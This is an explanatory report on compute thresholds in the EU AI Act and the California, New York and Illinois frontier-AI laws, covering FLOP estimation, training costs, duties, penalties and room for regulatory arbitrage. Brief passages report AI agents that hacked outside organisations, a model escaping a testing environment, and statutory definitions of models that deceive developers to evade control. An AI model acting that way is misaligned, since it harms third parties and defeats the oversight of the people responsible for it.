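# Training-compute thresholds in EU and US AI law: the gap between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and the room for regulatory arbitrage

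## How training compute is measured and where the two thresholds came from

The European Union, California and New York each have a law on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and all three identify those models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like the language models behind chatbots) is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has since January 2026 placed safety and transparency duties on developers of "frontier models", which begin at 10^26 operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, also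 begins at 10^26.

The US threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU threshold of 10^25. A model trained with an amount of compute between the two can therefore fall under the EU's heaviest rules for models and outside the US state laws altogether. A developer might try to arrange its training or releases so that only the lighter rules apply, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. The room for it depends first on what the two thresholds measure and why they are so far apart.

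Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training a model means running large amounts of data through it in batches and, after each batch, adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. People often confuse this total with a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. A footnote in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), an otherwise careful account of the EU negotiations, defines FLOPs as operations per second, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the same error.

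SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, used both computing speed and total training compute. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), defines a computing cluster by a speed of at least 10^20 operations per second and a covered model by a total above 10^26 operations. A cluster sustaining exactly 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26.

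### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on models. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute rather than count each operation. Developers may choose the method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

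One method works from the model's design. For a large dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. The six has a simple origin. To process a token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens:

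6 × 10^11 × 1.67×10^13 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

That model is right at the EU threshold. Reaching 10^26 FLOP requires a tenfold increase in the product of parameters and tokens, for example to about 316 billion parameters and 53 trillion tokens.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. Among the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters comes out at 7.5×10^22 FLOP and one with only 600 million parameters at 1.3×10^23, because the smaller model was trained on 36 trillion tokens and the larger one on 3.3 trillion. In a "mixture of experts" model, which routes each token through only part of the network, P in the formula must count only the parameters active for each token, so a model with a huge advertised size may have taken fairly modest compute to train.

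The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak achieved in practice. For Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used for training, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the chip performs about 4×10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44×10^18 per hour. Reaching 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours, and reaching 10^26 takes about 70 million. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 in 29 days and 10^26 in more than nine months. With 100,000 H100s, a developer would reach 10^26 in 29 days.

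Utilisation is the least certain input to this calculation. In one example, the Commission estimates that a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours used 6.5×10^23 FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation. At 40%, the estimate falls to about 5.3×10^23. A difference of that size doesn't matter for a model far from any threshold, but it could push a model whose developer has estimated 9×10^24 over the EU's 10^25 threshold.

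### What each threshold costs

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of training a model at each threshold in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). The calculation, from March 2024, assumes an H100 at $2 an hour, 40% utilisation and training in 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the more usual 16-bit ones but let the chip run about twice as fast. Clark then multiplies the result by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures. The table compares these results with the cost at the 16-bit rate from the worked example above, at the same rent, and with Clark's figure for the A100, Nvidia's previous generation of chip.

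| Assumptions | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit, $2 an hour (Clark) | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| The same, with 1.5× for failures (Clark) | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| H100, 16-bit, $2 an hour | $14 million | $139 million |
| A100, 16-bit, 60% utilisation, $0.80 an hour (Clark) | $12 million | $119 million |

These costs change with rental prices. At the 16-bit rate, each dollar of hourly rent adds about $7 million to the cost of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million to the cost of 10^26. The estimates cover only chip rental, not staff, data or experiments before the final run. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A page, gives a somewhat higher figure of tens of millions of euros for 10^25, citing 2024 research by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI.

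The Commission's guidelines count an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation as one FLOP each, so numerical precision doesn't affect the EU count. A developer that switches to 8-bit training roughly halves its bill without lowering its compute total. Cheaper arithmetic therefore lets more firms afford to train models that reach a threshold.

### Why lawmakers use compute, and what it misses

Lawmakers care whether a model can do dangerous things. Nobody can test that before the model exists, but its training compute is known in advance. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 policy paper, points out that developers plan the FLOP of a large training run carefully, for technical and financial reasons. It also reports that compute correlates with the breadth and depth of what models can do. The European Commission gives the more practical reason that compute combines parameters and data, which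 both matter, into a single number that a developer can work out without much trouble. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and most small companies without a written exemption.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, argue in *Beyond FLOPs* that FLOP is a poor measure of danger. They still want some kind of bright-line rule, because a multi-part qualitative test would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them.

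They object that compute is only one of the things that make a model capable. Better data, training methods and architectures all raise ability without adding compute. They cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Under the 6 × P × D formula, that means less than a sixth of the compute for models of equal size. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can also transfer strong abilities for a fraction of the FLOP. Some researchers therefore prefer "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for gains in algorithmic efficiency, though unlike chip hours it can't be read directly from a log.

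CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, also objects that a threshold in FLOP departs from technological neutrality, the legal principle that a law should not favour one technique over another. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn expect that such a threshold may move developers towards architectures that need less compute because the rules are lighter, whether or not those architectures are safer.

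Compute is also an indirect measure of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for its risk and compute as a more distant one, and concludes that compute thresholds should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. This objection has limited force against the EU and state laws, which use compute to trigger duties such as documentation and risk assessment, not to forbid anything. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* favours a similar role for compute, as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination.

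A compute threshold can impose some compliance work on the developer of a harmless model or, more seriously, let a dangerous model escape scrutiny entirely unless the regulator has another way to reach it. The Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold.

Both errors become more common over time. As chips get cheaper, more models cross a fixed threshold each year, including ordinary ones. As algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so capable ones can fall below the threshold. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommend that governments be able to replace the metric itself as well as update the number. That seems right, though it depends heavily on whether anyone makes those changes.

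### The American number

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* gave an example of a simple rule, which was to treat any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as potentially dangerous. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses.) On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to report their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Policy researchers were evidently discussing the 10^26 figure before the White House adopted it, but the order may not have taken it from this paper. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the administration meant its figures to be temporary, pending further consultation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

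By then the number had already appeared in a California bill, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024. The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have replaced the compute figures, but the dollar figures would have risen only with inflation.

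Clark estimated that in early 2024 a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $104 million with an allowance for failures and $69 million without it, so the bill's compute and dollar conditions nearly coincided. As prices fell, such a run would soon have cost too little to meet the dollar condition, and the effective threshold would have risen above 10^26. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models could pose similar or greater risks.

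Federal agencies also used compute thresholds for other purposes, and they did not always choose 10^26. The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 applied 10^26 to export controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. To restrict a rival's access to capital, the Treasury chose the same figure as the EU. Its rule on American investment in Chinese AI companies, in effect since January 2025, prohibits certain deals that involve systems above 10^25 FLOP and requires notice of others starting at 10^23.

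After the veto, Newsom commissioned the study that became the California report, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 figure but dropped the condition on training cost. A separate revenue test now determines which developers bear the heavier duties. Hardly anyone defended the figure as precise. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, as calling it "an acceptable starting point", and a critic from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, as calling it "an arbitrary proxy for capability and risk". New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, with the same 10^26 figure, in June 2025.

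### The European number

The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold. It focused on how AI systems are used, and Kutterer traces how general-purpose models were added later. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched, and still tied its rules to high-risk uses. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for duties covering every foundation model.

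A threshold became necessary only when the Parliament gave that up. After a negotiating session on 24 October 2023, the two sides seemed close to a tiered approach with stricter duties for the most powerful models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*. Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed a draft on 5 November. A further Spanish compromise, dated 7 December and leaked to the press, contained the presumption at 10^25 FLOP and gave the Commission power to amend the threshold as technology developed. Negotiators reached political agreement the next day.

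The Commission has since said in its questions and answers that the 10^25 threshold is there "to capture the most advanced models". In a later list of frequently asked questions, it explains that this much compute indicates that a model could significantly affect the EU market, through its reach or through harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. Neither explanation shows why the threshold should be 10^25 rather than, say, 3×10^25. The Commission did publish the basis for its much lower figure of 10^23, a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose at all. It used compute estimates for eight models with roughly a billion parameters each, which ranged from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn find no comparable rationale for either 10^25 or 10^26.

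The models of the time explain the tenfold gap between the thresholds better than the official texts do. In October 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed an initial threshold at the compute of current models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. Two days after the EU deal, Hacker's *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) counted GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models above 10^25. In May 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26, and the range from 10^26 to 10^27 beyond it. The EU negotiators therefore set their threshold just below the best existing models, while the White House set its threshold above all of them to cover the next generation. This is probably the best explanation for the gap, though it is an inference from timing.

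Commentators at the time disagreed over whether the EU's threshold was too high or too low. Hacker, a law professor, wanted 10^24, which would have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's Bard. He cited a study by The Future Society, a non-profit, that put compliance costs for models of that size at roughly 1% of development costs. Clark thought 10^25 would already cover more companies than regulators expected. Very few firms had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, and Clark guessed that the French company Mistral was among them. Later events have supported Clark's view. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold despite calls from experts and EU governments to update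 it.

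## What crossing the threshold does under each law

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also add smaller models to the category. California and New York define a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as does Illinois, which enacted a similar law in July 2026. Officials in these states can't exempt a particular model above that figure or add one below it. The three states also reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a test the EU doesn't have.

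### The EU presumption

A general-purpose model can fall into the EU category without crossing the compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

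A model trained with less compute can therefore qualify on its abilities alone. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model distilled from a much stronger one could in principle meet the test with a fraction of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission adds in its Q&A that some models behind the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach, scalability or scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in several steps.

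The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer whose model has high-impact capabilities to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of the developer knowing that it will. According to the passage of the Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, this is because developers plan large training runs well ahead and allocate the computing resources up front. A company that commits its chips to a run of 3×10^25 FLOP may therefore owe notice before training starts.

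When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, these arguments should concern the model's capabilities. A developer would presumably need test results showing that its model falls well short of the leading ones, perhaps because the training run was inefficient. The developer bears the burden of proof. If the arguments lack substance, the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The word "exceptionally" suggests that few developers will succeed this way.

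The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include compute, the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons. Article 52 offers this review only for designated models, not for models whose developers tried and failed to rebut the compute-based presumption.

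The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so by delegated act (a measure that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law, and that the Parliament or Council can block) when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for such changes. The word "necessary" leaves the Commission considerable discretion over timing, and the July 2026 text still has the original threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

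### Duties and enforcement in the EU

A developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP still has duties under the Act. Article 53 requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

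Above the threshold, Article 55 adds more demanding duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it behave badly), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet these duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

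The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require measures to reduce risk. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million maximum applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30% of it.

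These fines apply to all general-purpose models, not only those with systemic risk. A developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP has fewer duties, but the maximum fine for breaching them is the same.

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it held with developers throughout the first year. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, so the classification already affects how closely the AI Office examines a company.

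The first serious test of the EU AI Act came from safety incidents. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Lawyers were contesting the Act's reach, and it is unclear whether it covers a model that escapes from a testing environment (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed the Commission's questions to the two companies among the latest developments.

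### California's two tests

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun training one and intends to use that much compute. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

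Every frontier developer, however small, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report can be short, but it must give the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The basic report does not have to cover risk. Frontier developers also must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

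The law defines such incidents narrowly. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Developers must also report loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, if either causes death or bodily injury. Finally, they must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer would probably not have to report an agent that broke into another company's systems and injured nobody, unless the agent had also deceived the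 developer in this way. California might therefore require no report of incidents like those that led to the EU's investigation.

Large frontier developers must do much more. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and their results. It must also send summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use to the state, every three months by default.

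Under California's act, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers. The penalties are up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited statement or breaking the developer's own framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report and report incidents, but face no civil penalty under the act if they don't. The whistleblower provisions can be enforced against any frontier developer. They forbid retaliation against employees who handle safety incidents if they disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and a court can issue injunctions and award attorney's fees.

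Those provisions are also the only part of the California law that covers models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. They define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models in general, whereas the rest of the act refers to frontier models. An employee of a frontier developer who discloses a danger from one of its intermediate models therefore has the same protection. The protection doesn't apply if the company has never started training a frontier model.

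Only California's legislature can change the definitions, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered and whether outsiders can verify this. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that suits the act's purposes. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

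### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used compute to decide which developers were large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Governor Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

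The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and its provisions on frameworks and transparency reports now match California's almost word for word. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* identifies the remaining differences. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the period can begin as soon as they have grounds for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. New York's act exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state and has no whistleblower provisions. It also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, while California's act does not state an equivalent condition.

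New York also requires a form of registration. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement covering its ownership, offices and contacts. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

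The regulator, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, so the act's duties may grow without a vote in the legislature. But the 10^26 figure is in the statute, and the office can only recommend changing it, in annual reports that begin in 2028.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It has the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test. The online copy of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits the superscript and gives the threshold as "1026". The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish their frameworks.

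The Illinois act's main novelty is an annual audit, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after 2028 begins has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

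The Illinois act carries maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the act, applied these penalties only to large frontier developers and counted failure to obtain an audit as a violation.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. But as of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

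### The four laws side by side

In the table, "all" means every frontier developer and "large" means those with revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Compute threshold | Other tests | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 (presumption) | High-impact capabilities or Commission designation can bring in smaller models; developers can contest the presumption | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
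| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 (definition) | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Frontier developers | All: basic transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection. Large: published framework and risk summaries | $1 million per violation (large only) |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10^26 (definition) | Same revenue test; link to New York; exemption for academic research | Frontier developers | All: basic transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Large: framework, risk summaries and disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations (large only) |
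| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act, from January 2027 | Above 10^26 (definition) | Same revenue test | Frontier developers | All: basic transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection. Large: disclosure statement; from 2028, framework and annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations (large only) |

### What the presumption changes

A developer that stops training at 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, avoids the presumption, but its model may still fall into the systemic-risk category. If the model performs as well as the leading ones, it has high-impact capabilities, and the developer must notify the Commission. If the developer doesn't, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it. Stopping at 9×10^25 FLOP, just below the US threshold, is safer under US law. However capable the model is, the three states'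 frontier rules impose no duties on its developer for that model, except that California's whistleblower protection applies if the company has trained a frontier model before.

A developer whose model was trained with 1.2×10^26 operations but performs poorly can't ask California for an exemption, though in the EU it could try to rebut the presumption.

On paper, the EU rule leaves less room for a developer to gain from staying just under the threshold. How much less depends on whether the Commission looks for capable models below 10^25 FLOP, and it has limited capacity to do so. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising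 general-purpose models by 2030. A small unit will probably concentrate on models whose developers have notified it and on incidents already in the news. A little-known model at 9×10^24 FLOP would therefore have a fair chance of escaping attention, although a widely used one would not.

The fixed US definition has the advantage that a developer can work out its legal position before it starts training. An EU developer below the threshold has to judge whether its model matches the most advanced ones, and that comparison changes each time a competitor releases a better model.

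### What the revenue test changes

The revenue test matters for a well-funded company with modest sales. Suppose a start-up with $200 million in revenue trains a model with 3×10^26 FLOP. At the rental prices used earlier, renting the chips alone would cost roughly $200 million to $420 million, which is more than it could pay from its sales, but large investors could cover it. In the EU, the start-up would have every duty that applies to Google. In California, it would have to publish a basic transparency report, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. It would not need a framework or a published risk assessment, and it would not face civil penalties from the attorney general under the act.

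A large company can't get the same treatment by moving its training into a subsidiary, because the $500 million includes the revenue of affiliates. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner, so the revenue of a minority investor without control doesn't count. A start-up that has taken billions from a large technology company can therefore remain a small developer until the calendar year after its own revenue exceeds $500 million, because the test uses the previous year's revenue.

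However, revenue never substitutes for compute. A company with $100 billion in sales whose largest model took 9×10^25 operations is not a frontier developer. Even after the company trains a frontier model, its framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it can omit an intermediate model released alongside them.

### What a developer gains by staying below

A developer below 10^26 FLOP has almost no duties under the state laws, whereas one below 10^25 in the EU must still meet the general duties on documentation and copyright. The state duties are also lighter. Gluck observes that neither California nor New York explicitly requires a developer to perform specific tests. Both require it to describe its approach, publish the description and follow it. In the EU, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate its model.

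The biggest companies would gain little by staying below California's threshold. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly makes an existing practice compulsory. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million mark and a far smaller share for the largest companies, although penalties for separate violations can add up. The EU maximum is at least 3% of turnover, and the Commission can also seek a model's withdrawal. A company that cared only about legal exposure would therefore have a much stronger reason to stay below 10^25 FLOP in Europe than below 10^26 in California.

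Illinois's annual audit requirement may narrow that difference from 2028. Outside auditors will have access to unredacted documents, which makes it easier to detect when a company has broken a promise. The audit is also a new cost, even for a company that already publishes a framework. But it applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which are the best able to pay for it and the least likely to give up a more capable model to avoid it.

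## What each law counts toward the total

A developer can't tell whether a model crosses a threshold until it knows which operations to count. Pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of data, clearly counts. Developers then use more compute on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever scored well), generating synthetic training data with a model, and runs that fail. The European Commission has published detailed instructions on most of these items, while California and New York have one sentence each. The same training can therefore have different totals under EU and California law.

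### The operative words

The EU threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. According to the Act's preamble, this covers "the activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In the annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. The Commission also lists exclusions, which it expects to change as technology evolves. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

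For the Commission's 10^23 FLOP test of whether a model is general-purpose, developers count only the compute that directly updates parameters. The 10^25 test covers more, so a developer can't reuse that figure without adding the other items.

Under California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total "shall include" the "computing for the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. Neither act defines these terms or lists exclusions. "Include" normally introduces a list that need not be complete, so the named items are best read as a minimum, and other compute may count if the developer used it to train the model.

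The table compares the items. "Not addressed" means that the text has no wording on the item, which leaves open whether it counts.

| Item | EU (Act and Commission guidelines) | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included: "pre-training" | Included: "the original training run" |
| Fine-tuning | Included: "fine-tuning" | Included: "any subsequent fine-tuning" |
| Reinforcement learning: parameter updates | Included: "compute directly contributing to parameter updates" | Included: "reinforcement learning" |
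| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | Not named, but included under the general rule | Not addressed separately; probably part of "reinforcement learning" |
| Private synthetic data | Included: "forward passes used to generate the data, including discarded data" | Not addressed |
| Public synthetic data | Excluded: "synthetic data which is publicly accessible" | Not addressed |
| Distillation: training the teacher model | Excluded: "compute used to train parent model(s)" | Not addressed |
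| Merged models | Included: "compute used to train the combined model weights" | Not addressed, unless merging is a "material modification" |
| Failed runs and experiments | Excluded if they help "only through lessons learnt by humans" | Not addressed |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) | Excluded: "purely diagnostic processes" | Not addressed |
| Training reward models, which score answers | Excluded: "auxiliary model(s)" | Not addressed |
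| Number formats | "Floating point operations", at any precision | "Integer or floating-point operations" |
| Permitted estimation error | 30% | Not addressed |

All three laws add up compute over time. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, including training after release. The word "subsequent" in the state laws has a similar effect. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that later training could push a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not. A model released at 9×10^25 FLOP would become a frontier model after another 1.1×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

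### Generating answers in reinforcement learning

In a typical round of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. The adjustment is plainly training, but writing the answers uses the same kind of computation as a chatbot answering a customer, and it can take much more compute than the adjustment.

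Under the approximations behind the 6 × P × D formula, generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one token takes about six. If a developer trains on every token the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the total. If the developer generates twelve tokens for each one it trains on and discards the rest, generation takes 24 operations per parameter for every six spent on training, or 80% of the total.

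Some systems have used far more compute to generate training data than to train on it. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (not the 2024 paper with the same main title), examines AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to choose each move during self-play and about 10^11 to train on that move, so generating the moves took over 500 times as much compute as training on them. Counting only parameter updates would have missed nearly all the compute used to develop the program.

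The study recommends counting such self-play, because the moves depended on the model's state at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different model. The general rule covers generation during reinforcement learning, though the Commission's guidelines don't mention it by name. The answers are also private data that a model generated for training, which the guidelines explicitly include.

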